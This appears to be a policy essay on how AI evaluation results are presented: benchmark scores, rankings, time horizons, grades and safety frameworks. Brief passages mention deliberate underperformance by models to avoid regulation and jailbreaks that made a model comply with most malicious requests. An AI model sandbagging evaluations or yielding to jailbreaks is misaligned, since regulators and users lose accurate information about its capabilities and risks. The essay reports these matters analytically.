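Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a way to make the comparison in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's research centre, and their proposal is not official policy. They applied principal component analysis to the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of results that accounts for most of the differences between models.

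To score a model, the regulator would write each result as a number between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a weight: 3.27 for science (GPQA Diamond), 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH level 5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). The score is the sum of the four products minus 5.25.

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model, which the regulator would choose. The proposal uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its example, with a score of 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the bar every six months, and state that some models would leave the class as it rose. Invented results for two models show how:

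| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under review | 75% | 55% | 70% | 90% | 1.89 |
| New reference model | 90% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 3.77 |

The model under review is well above GPT-4o and belongs to the class. Once the regulator adopts the new reference model, the model under review drops out, even though its answers to the same questions have not changed. (A real review would also recalculate the weights.) The regulator has to change the reference model because of the Act's definition, not the mathematics. The method works with any reference model, and a regulator that kept GPT-4o permanently would have an absolute test.

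Such a test reverses the usual incentive by giving companies that want to avoid regulation a reason to seek a low score. Eriksson and colleagues found research showing that developers can program models to underperform on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, since companies also use the same benchmarks to advertise their models. If they are right, competition for rank helps the regulator by giving companies a reason to reveal what their models can do. As a further check, the regulator would use its own result instead of the company's if its own was substantially higher.

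### The gap between the United States and China

American officials measure Chinese models mostly by how far they are behind American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests models for the government. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier.

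The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* gives different estimates. It quotes DeepSeek's own figure of a three-to-six-month lag, and mentions estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. DeepSeek has an interest in reporting a small gap, though admitting to any lag suggests some candour. The Council adds that the gap may be widening, as American companies use AI to speed up their next models.

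A lag in months is a relative measure, but a fairly informative one. An eight-month lag means that the model roughly equals the best models of eight months earlier. The Council names some that DeepSeek considers comparable, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so anyone who knows what those models could do learns something about DeepSeek's level. The lag also helps with planning. If an American model crosses a dangerous threshold in January and the lag stays at eight months, a Chinese model that anyone can download will cross it in September. With a lag of three months, that would happen in April.

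Percentages of an Arena score are much harder to interpret. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index put the best American model on Arena 9.26% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.70% ahead in February 2025. The gap did narrow, but the percentages depend on the 1,000 points that Arena adds to every score by convention. A model with 1,400 points leads one with 1,376 by 1.7%. Without the added 1,000, the same lead would be 6.4%, though the leader should win 53.4% of the votes in both cases.

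Officials have tended to cite how models rank against each other. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The 8% rate also deserved attention, because American agencies are far more likely to use the American models than DeepSeek's.

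It is harder to show that the size of the gap has changed a decision. People can cite a small gap to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, because China is about to catch up, or for looser ones, because the controls have failed. They can also cite a large gap for either. The comparison is still appropriate for military rivalry, since each side's position depends on what the other can do, but it's less suitable for deciding how to protect a hospital. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models in cybersecurity. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within days. A hospital would need to know whether the model could break into an ordinary network, which even a model well below the best might be able to do.

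### Third place as a national goal

Some governments want a high rank for its own sake, as many did in the World Bank's index. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has made it national policy for the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Since the United States and China are far ahead, the goal amounts to third place, but there is no agreed list of who is third. The Global AI Index, published by the British company Tortoise Media, put South Korea sixth in 2024, and a different choice of indicators could change that rank even if Korean AI stayed the same.

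The Korean government's programme for home-grown models, launched in 2025, has a more specific target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. This is easier to check than a national rank, but it still moves with the leaders, and it becomes lenient on tests where they score close to 100%. If the leader answers 98% of questions correctly, a Korean model needs 93.1%, and at that score it would make more than three times as many mistakes.

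The "top three" goal is easy to state in a speech, and it can hold a coalition of ministries and companies together, which a list of reliability targets probably couldn't do. The domestic programme also aims to reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers by giving it its own models, which rankings don't measure.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

The large developers' safety policies set their thresholds in absolute terms, by what a model can do, but several let the safeguards depend on what competitors do.

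The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it has confirmed the facts, acknowledges the change publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. That last condition is relative, so a company could meet it with weak safeguards if its rival had almost none. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that some protections have much less value unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which it would also press the US government to regulate.

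The companies argue that one careful developer can't make the world safe. How good this argument is depends on the kind of risk. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, a second model with weak safeguards adds little risk, and the clauses make sense. But one company's caution does reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk a year of a disaster caused by their own model. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one company removes its risk entirely, the chance falls to 7.8%, a drop of nearly two percentage points, even if the other four do nothing to reduce theirs.

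Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that when careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. According to *Time*, Anthropic promises in the new policy to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

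If a safety measure depends on a company being in first place, someone has to decide which company is first. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked an Anthropic model first in its index, while two Google models led Arena's table. Anthropic's leaders have information that no public table contains, but a delay would also hurt their own company.

Critics have not accepted the company's reasons. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, and the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Clauses like these can also lead the whole field to loosen its safeguards because of one careless company, if every developer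 may relax its own when another does.

Anthropic wants the restraint to be collective. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he wants outside evaluators and a waiver from antitrust law so that rivals can coordinate on safety. She adds that Europe had already written much of this into law in August 2025.

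### A result that touched an official standard

Officials can respond quickly to an absolute result when it concerns one of their own standards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, including a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems from the same family. On 3 December, NIST, the agency that sets those standards, said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in both standards.

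NIST defines the strength of these standards by a threshold: breaking them must take at least as much effort as breaking a well-studied older cipher. Whether the new attack brought the effort below that threshold did not depend on the rank of Anthropic's model. A panel of cryptographers had already concluded that the attack did not break the standards, though the panel expected the attack to improve.

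CAISI, which reports how many months Chinese models are behind the frontier, is part of NIST, so a general preference for ranks among officials can't easily explain why its reports differ from NIST's response. A possible explanation is that NIST has spent years defining how strong encryption must be, while no government has an equally settled definition of how capable an AI model may become. One case can't prove this, and cryptography has other advantages over AI evaluation, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

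### Tests in American bills

Members of Congress have proposed rules that rely less on comparisons between models, though none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the main proposals. Three of them would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, however those models rank against their rivals.

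Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so its reach depends on how "advanced" is defined. The EU resorted to comparing models with one another to define this. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so the regulator would need a scale to measure that growth.

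None of the three would override stronger state laws. California already has a law, signed in September 2025, that covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds don't depend on how many models could cause such an incident, but someone still has to estimate whether a given model could.

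An absolute test can also be set too low or too high. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. *Reason* magazine objected in November 2026 that this would criminalise AI that people already use. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, sets a much higher bar. The government could stop a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and by then a model with downloadable weights could be on thousands of computers.

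## Interviews and polls: what readers of evaluations say they use

Laws and official reports show which measures governments write down, but not how government staff read test results. Three papers published in 2026 report interviews with people who use AI evaluations or choose models at work.

### Little time and unreadable scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 12 evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff from nine organisations, held between February and April while the team was designing a common format for test results. All five policy participants said policymakers have too little time to piece together technical results and need clear takeaways.

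This supports the idea that readers have limited attention, though much of the evidence is second-hand. Three of the five interviewees run or lead evaluations at government agencies, so they were partly describing the people who read their work. The interviewers' list of questions also mentioned time constraints, which made the subject more likely to come up.

The participants shared four main concerns: whether others could repeat a test, whether its documentation was complete, who had reported the result, and whether scores from different sources were comparable. None of these is a request for a ranking. The last concern seems justified, because three organisations' published scores for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

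For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 City of Amsterdam staff, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city chooses language models. Even interviewees with technical skills found leaderboards hard to navigate and did not know common benchmarks such as MMLU. Interviewees couldn't tell what a score would mean for their own project.

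They also said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another might do the job equally well and suit the city's values better. Of the interview evidence, this comes closest to supporting the claim that people rely on ranks because their attention is limited. The evaluability hypothesis would predict it, since someone who can't interpret 88% can still see that it is more than 85%. But the staff were guessing at their own behaviour, and Samson and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 agreed.

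Amsterdam's staff also disagreed about what makes a model good. Six of the seven experts on an advisory board gave inclusion the highest possible score when rating ten values. The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered similar questions cared far more about quality and factual accuracy than about inclusion or sustainability. Any single ranking of models would have to weight one group's priorities above the other's.

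### When people want an absolute measure

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people compare models partly because they can't find absolute results they trust. The study interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024: eight from research, eight from product development and three from policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few read a score as an absolute signal.

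One policy participant said that benchmarks meant to inform policy require understanding "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". He thought relative comparisons were feasible but found a model's absolute risk much harder to assess, because people use models differently from how benchmarks test them. His view fits the theory of rational inattention, which predicts that people responsible for safeguards will want absolute measures, but he is only one person.

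One machine learning manager used benchmarks to compare a new version of a model with the previous one, rather than with rival models. Across the interviews, a poor score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it approved, so benchmarks worked more like a minimum standard than a ranking. One software developer, however, had never seen a benchmark decide whether a product launched.

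In academic research, a better score could be enough by itself. The leader of an AI team told the interviewers that a paper won't get published unless it beats the benchmark.

### Eight researchers who distrust leaderboards

For *The Trust Paradox*, a researcher at the University of Waterloo interviewed five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science. According to the paper, all eight distrusted leaderboards but still treated them as a rough guide. One used them to "limit my search space".

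All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on people's votes, such as Arena, to those based on fixed tests, partly because votes seemed easier to understand. One participant admitted to not knowing what it means "if MMLU is 68% or 72%". But five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interviewer showed everyone examples of the main types, so some were giving first impressions.

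The paper also counts how participants said they choose a model:

| How participants choose a model | Number of the eight |
|---|---|
| Recommendations from colleagues and other people they trust | 7 |
| Cost | 5 |
| Trial and error | 4 |
| Leaderboards, to narrow down the options | 3 |

The paper's text gives higher figures for the last two, with seven participants relying heavily on their own tests and all eight making some use of leaderboards. Either way, participants described colleagues as their main source. Those colleagues may have based their opinions on a leaderboard, so rankings could still have an indirect influence.

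Some participants settled for a model that was good enough, and participants generally kept using a model they were satisfied with in later projects. They judged a model's level of performance by trying it. Rank mattered most to the three participants who study language processing, because reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the top models. The other participants reported no such pressure. The language researchers' attention to rank seems to come more from this professional expectation than from a shortage of time.

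Eight people recruited mostly through one university can't show how common any of this is. Even if they had been a random sample of computer scientists, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 47% to more than 99%. Reuel and colleagues also recruited participants through personal networks and warn that they may have missed critical views.

People also don't always know what influences them, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. Someone swayed by the ranks in Chun and Larrick's restaurant experiment might sincerely have said that they chose based on the quality of the food. Researchers may also exaggerate their distrust of leaderboards because it sounds more expert than relying on them. Interviews could therefore understate the influence of rank, and finding out by how much would require records of what people looked at before they chose a model.

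### Company buyers and legislative staff

Surveys of company buyers are larger, but the firms that run them often have a stake in the results. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which disclosed that it invests in OpenAI, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's largest companies. It concluded that the market was changing too fast to name a lasting winner. More than 80% of the companies were testing or using three or more families of models, partly to match models to tasks. A buyer with three suppliers has less need to know which one ranks first, though the firm asks in its article who is "the actual king of enterprise AI".

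Company buyers in a survey published by Fortune (2026) in March wanted, among other things, tools that connect to the software they already use for staff records, customer data and communication. They were not asking for smarter models. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* describes research by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which found that companies put performance ahead of price and that developers tend to stay with the model they have chosen.

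Both results could be true if buyers first insist on good performance and then care more about whether a model fits their systems. If buyers stay with the model they choose, weekly changes in the rankings would also matter less to them. But these findings describe what companies want and buy, and companies may still have used a leaderboard to decide which models to consider.

No published survey appears to cover how legislative staff read AI evaluations. The closest evidence comes from one participant in Reuel and colleagues' interviews, a policy assistant to a European Union politician.

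Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that policymakers and business leaders rely on benchmarks because they have little other evidence. They point out that an "11% hallucination rate" rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions. Drawing on research into how experts communicate with the public, they suggest that leaders most need a simple idea of a system's value and risk that they can act on. They offer no survey data, and they are promoting a project that would supply the missing evidence. If they are right, though, officials turn to comparisons mostly because they lack a usable absolute measure, and having more time to read would not change that.

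### What the public worries about

Public polls have far more respondents than any of the interview studies, but they mostly cover AI in general instead of particular models. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The share who chose "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

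The same poll asked what the government should prioritise. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar worries that month, with 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to do harm and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

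These concerns are about how fast AI is progressing and how dangerous it is, and a ranking measures neither. The public seems to judge danger mostly from other sources. Quinnipiac's pollsters noted that their survey followed warnings about rogue AI agents, which people could understand without knowing any model's score.

The polls can't show what holds people's attention, however, because the pollsters chose the subject and usually supplied the possible answers. Someone who rarely thinks about AI can still tell an interviewer that it is moving too fast.

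People also care about which country is ahead, and their answers vary with how pollsters present the choice. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey would accept stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead.

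A September Politico poll found less willingness to fall behind. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. If the split was close to even, some people must have seen that possibility and still found slowing down unacceptable, because 63% and 50% add up to more than 100%. National rank mattered a great deal to them.

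*What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 43% of Americans surveyed in June called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. But *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that more than a third of Americans in the same survey thought China was ahead, and Pew found that another 33% were not sure which country was. That leaves less than a third for every other answer, including that the United States was ahead.

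That spring, CAISI had found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the frontier. If model rankings were the main thing the public noticed about AI, more people would probably have put the United States first. But the survey question was about AI in general, so respondents thinking of robots and factories could reasonably have chosen China regardless of the leaderboards.

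## Other ways to report evaluation results, and how they have fared

Policy staff want test results that they can take in quickly. A rank is quick to read but shows only who is ahead, so evaluators have been trying other short formats. Some of these were used in public grades for restaurants, refrigerators and heart surgeons long before they were applied to chatbots, and researchers have studied how customers and the graded businesses responded.

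### Tiers in place of exact ranks

A tiered table gives models the same rank when the data cannot separate them. Arena's rank intervals already contain enough information to build one, and readers would see five models tied for first instead of one ranked above the other four.

It is hard to decide where to draw the lines between groups. Suppose three models score 1,507, 1,500 and 1,493, each with a margin of error of 5 points. The margin on the gap between any two of them is about 7.1 points, so the votes show a clear difference only between the first and third. Any grouping will therefore either separate two models that may be equal or put together two that are not.

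Intervals avoid this problem because each model has its own range, though they are harder to read. For benchmarks with many tasks, Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate the range of ranks a model would probably get on a new task of the same kind. They tested the method on 44 prediction models and 51 datasets. A buyer with an unusual task may learn more from that range than from a model's rank on the average of all tasks.

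Tiers suit readers who only want a shortlist, as many college applicants seem to. But every tier has a cutoff, and American colleges just outside the first page of a ranking lost applicants to nearly identical colleges on it. Tiers are also still relative, so the top one may consist entirely of models that are not good enough.

### Units that people already know

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports model performance in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

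METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on every task and then fits a curve that relates success to human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

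In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November 2026 METR published a new version of its chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. The long-run trend in METR's original paper was a doubling every six to seven months.

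When people forecast a level like this, they can later measure how far off they were. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this estimate was much too low, and by November the best time horizon was about a working week. If she had predicted only which company would lead, she could have been right while misjudging how capable the models would be.

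The chart also counts against the strong claim that readers ignore absolute measures. It is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) mentions a description of it as "the most important chart in the world". Readers already understand hours of work, and a steep line is as easy to describe in a headline as a new leader in a ranking.

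### How people misread time horizons

People still misunderstand the chart despite its fame. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR staff member, Sydney Von Arx, who thinks that people are "reading too much into the graph". In January METR (2026) published a list of corrections by one of the original paper's main authors.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human four hours. The most common mistake is to read it as the time a model can work alone, but a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the human. A horizon measured on one kind of work also may not apply to another. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mostly because models' vision is poor, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

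A 50% chance of success is also too low for many jobs. The METR author notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the curve above, with a β of 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks shorter than about 49 minutes. This figure is an extrapolation, because METR considers its set of tasks too small to measure such high reliability.

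Even the 50% figure averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varying results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks fell into each group could use the model with more confidence than the average suggests.

The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5 the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and for Opus 4.6 from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's author therefore sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Publishing a ranking of models by time horizon would bring back the problems of a leaderboard.

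Statisticians disagree with some of METR's choices but mostly confirm the trend. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable, rising by 28% to 47% when the calculation counted people who tried a task and failed. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the human times came from a small, biased sample of people.

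Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

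### Outgrowing the scale

The time horizon is an absolute measure, but like other benchmarks, it eventually could not distinguish between very capable models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set of tasks contained few that the newest models could not complete. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

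The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that requires judgement. The headline figure of "a working week" does not reflect these results because it describes tasks with answers that a computer can check.

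OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does real work inside their own companies. Faisal reports that OpenAI's data show the same weakness in judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares both companies' data with METR's trend at a success rate of 80%. He puts the METR-style time horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, which works out at about 12 minutes.

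Naam's ratio of 133 probably overstates the disagreement. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, and the ratio falls to 33 when he compares matching models. Staff also choose which tasks to give their agents, and some of those tasks may have been impossible. Still, a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss, and a figure based on real work would give readers a better idea of a model's usefulness than METR's horizon alone.

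### Floors as well as ceilings

Most benchmarks measure how hard a problem a model can solve, but a user may care more about how often it fails at something easy. An evaluator could measure this by asking a model several times each question in a set that people find easy, and counting only the questions it gets right every time.

Suppose a model answers 97% of the questions correctly on a single try. If it always failed the same 3%, requiring five correct answers in a row would not lower its score. If it instead had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, it would get all five right only 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86), and someone who got one good answer to a question would have less reason to trust the next one than in the first case.

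A leaderboard of single-try scores would rank these two kinds of model equally. GPT-5 showed both patterns on METR's tasks, always failing some and succeeding only some of the time on others.

Measuring a floor takes many trials when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tries without a failure. With 500 questions and no failures, the evaluator could only rule out a failure rate above about 0.6%. A METR author expects that even a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length.

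### Thresholds that trigger action

With a threshold, readers do not have to interpret a score, because whoever set the threshold has already decided what should happen at that level. But someone still has to determine whether a model has reached it.

According to Naam, Anthropic says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. A company that expects to cross a threshold can prepare early, but outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a test result.

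METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside check. METR had extensive access to the company and found, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

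Such access did not settle the matter either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. The judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold may have a margin of error as wide as that of an Arena score.

### Avoiding the hard cases

People can also reach a good absolute score by choosing what they are measured on. The best evidence comes from the death rates that New York and Pennsylvania published for heart surgery in the 1990s. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove and colleagues compared Medicare patients in these states with patients elsewhere. They found that publishing the rates helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led surgeons and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Treatment became more expensive and health outcomes got worse, particularly for very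 ill patients, at least in the short run.

Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, which should have removed the reason to avoid anyone, but only a nearly complete adjustment does that. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk, so 2.8 deaths are likely. If the adjustment accounts for only half of the sicker patients' extra risk, the surgeon's expected number of deaths is 1.9, and a competent surgeon looks 47% worse than expected, a difference that refusing the 20 sickest patients would remove.

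*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) found that the adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, a result that supporters of the report cards can cite. Some of that fall may be real improvement, but the figure covers only people who had surgery, not those whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues' result is the better guide to the overall effect because they looked at everyone at risk.

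An AI developer could likewise lower a model's failure rate by training it to refuse difficult requests, or by leaving situations where it fails out of the test. A published failure rate is therefore more useful when it comes with the share of requests the model refused and when someone other than the developer chose the test.

### Grades

A grade condenses a level into one word or letter. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades how often models give harmful answers. Its AILuminate test sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. It uses words instead of letters:

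| AILuminate grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from existing models that MLCommons chose, so only the top grade is fully absolute. The other grades work like absolute ones as long as the reference stays fixed. If MLCommons replaced the reference models with safer ones, a product could fall from Good to Fair even if its answers did not change. No model received Excellent in the first results, from December 2024. The first version used single prompts, so it could not show which requests a model might comply with during a long conversation.

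The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies instead of models. For its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts reviews evidence about risk assessment, safety policies, information sharing and other areas, and assigns letter grades. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. Five of the eight companies got overall grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control very advanced AI.

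Companies can still quote their position, but the grade beside it shows that the panel thought even the leaders were mediocre. The weakness is that the grade depends on the graders' views. The institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and experts with other views might have given the same companies a B. Some of the marks also depend on what companies publish, so a company could improve its grade by publishing a better policy without making its models safer.

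### Restaurants and refrigerators

Restaurant grades were for years the standard example of a simple disclosure that worked. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers' spending became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

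In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed the health effect. With more data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state just before grading began, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. They found the same apparent effect in other southern counties, where restaurant grading had not changed.

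The original study shows why a change in readers' behaviour does not prove that a format works. Diners may well have noticed the grades, but the grades were meant to prevent illness. Higher inspection scores do not prove that kitchens are cleaner either. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, inspections were inconsistent, and disputes over grades took up time that inspectors could have spent on more dangerous kitchens.

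By contrast, products carrying the European Union's energy label really improved, beyond the top of its original A to G scale. As more refrigerators and washing machines reached the top class, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. By then, an appliance marked A could be among the least efficient on sale.

In *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (2012), Heinzle and Wüstenhagen tested the extra classes on German consumers choosing a television. The consumers gave efficiency less weight when the label included these classes than when it ran from A to G. The difference between A and A++ evidently looked smaller to them than the difference between C and A.

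In 2021 the EU returned to an A to G energy scale for several kinds of appliance, with requirements so strict that the top class began almost empty. A fridge can therefore lose its A+++ without using more electricity, much as a model can drop out of the AI Act's top class while keeping all its abilities. The EU's rules call for a review when 30% of the units sold reach class A, or half reach A and B. But the energy label also prints consumption in kilowatt-hours, which rescaling does not affect. An AI grade could likewise appear beside a failure rate. The grade would need more frequent reviews than the appliance classes, because the EU aimed for its new classes to last about ten years and METR's tasks ran out in less than two.

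### Records and labels

Another approach keeps all the details but varies how much of them each reader sees. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a website that collects published results in one format. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Readers can trace each score to the exact part of a benchmark and the scoring rule that produced it. For example, they can see that GPT-5's "MATH" score of 99.4% comes from one particular 500-question version.

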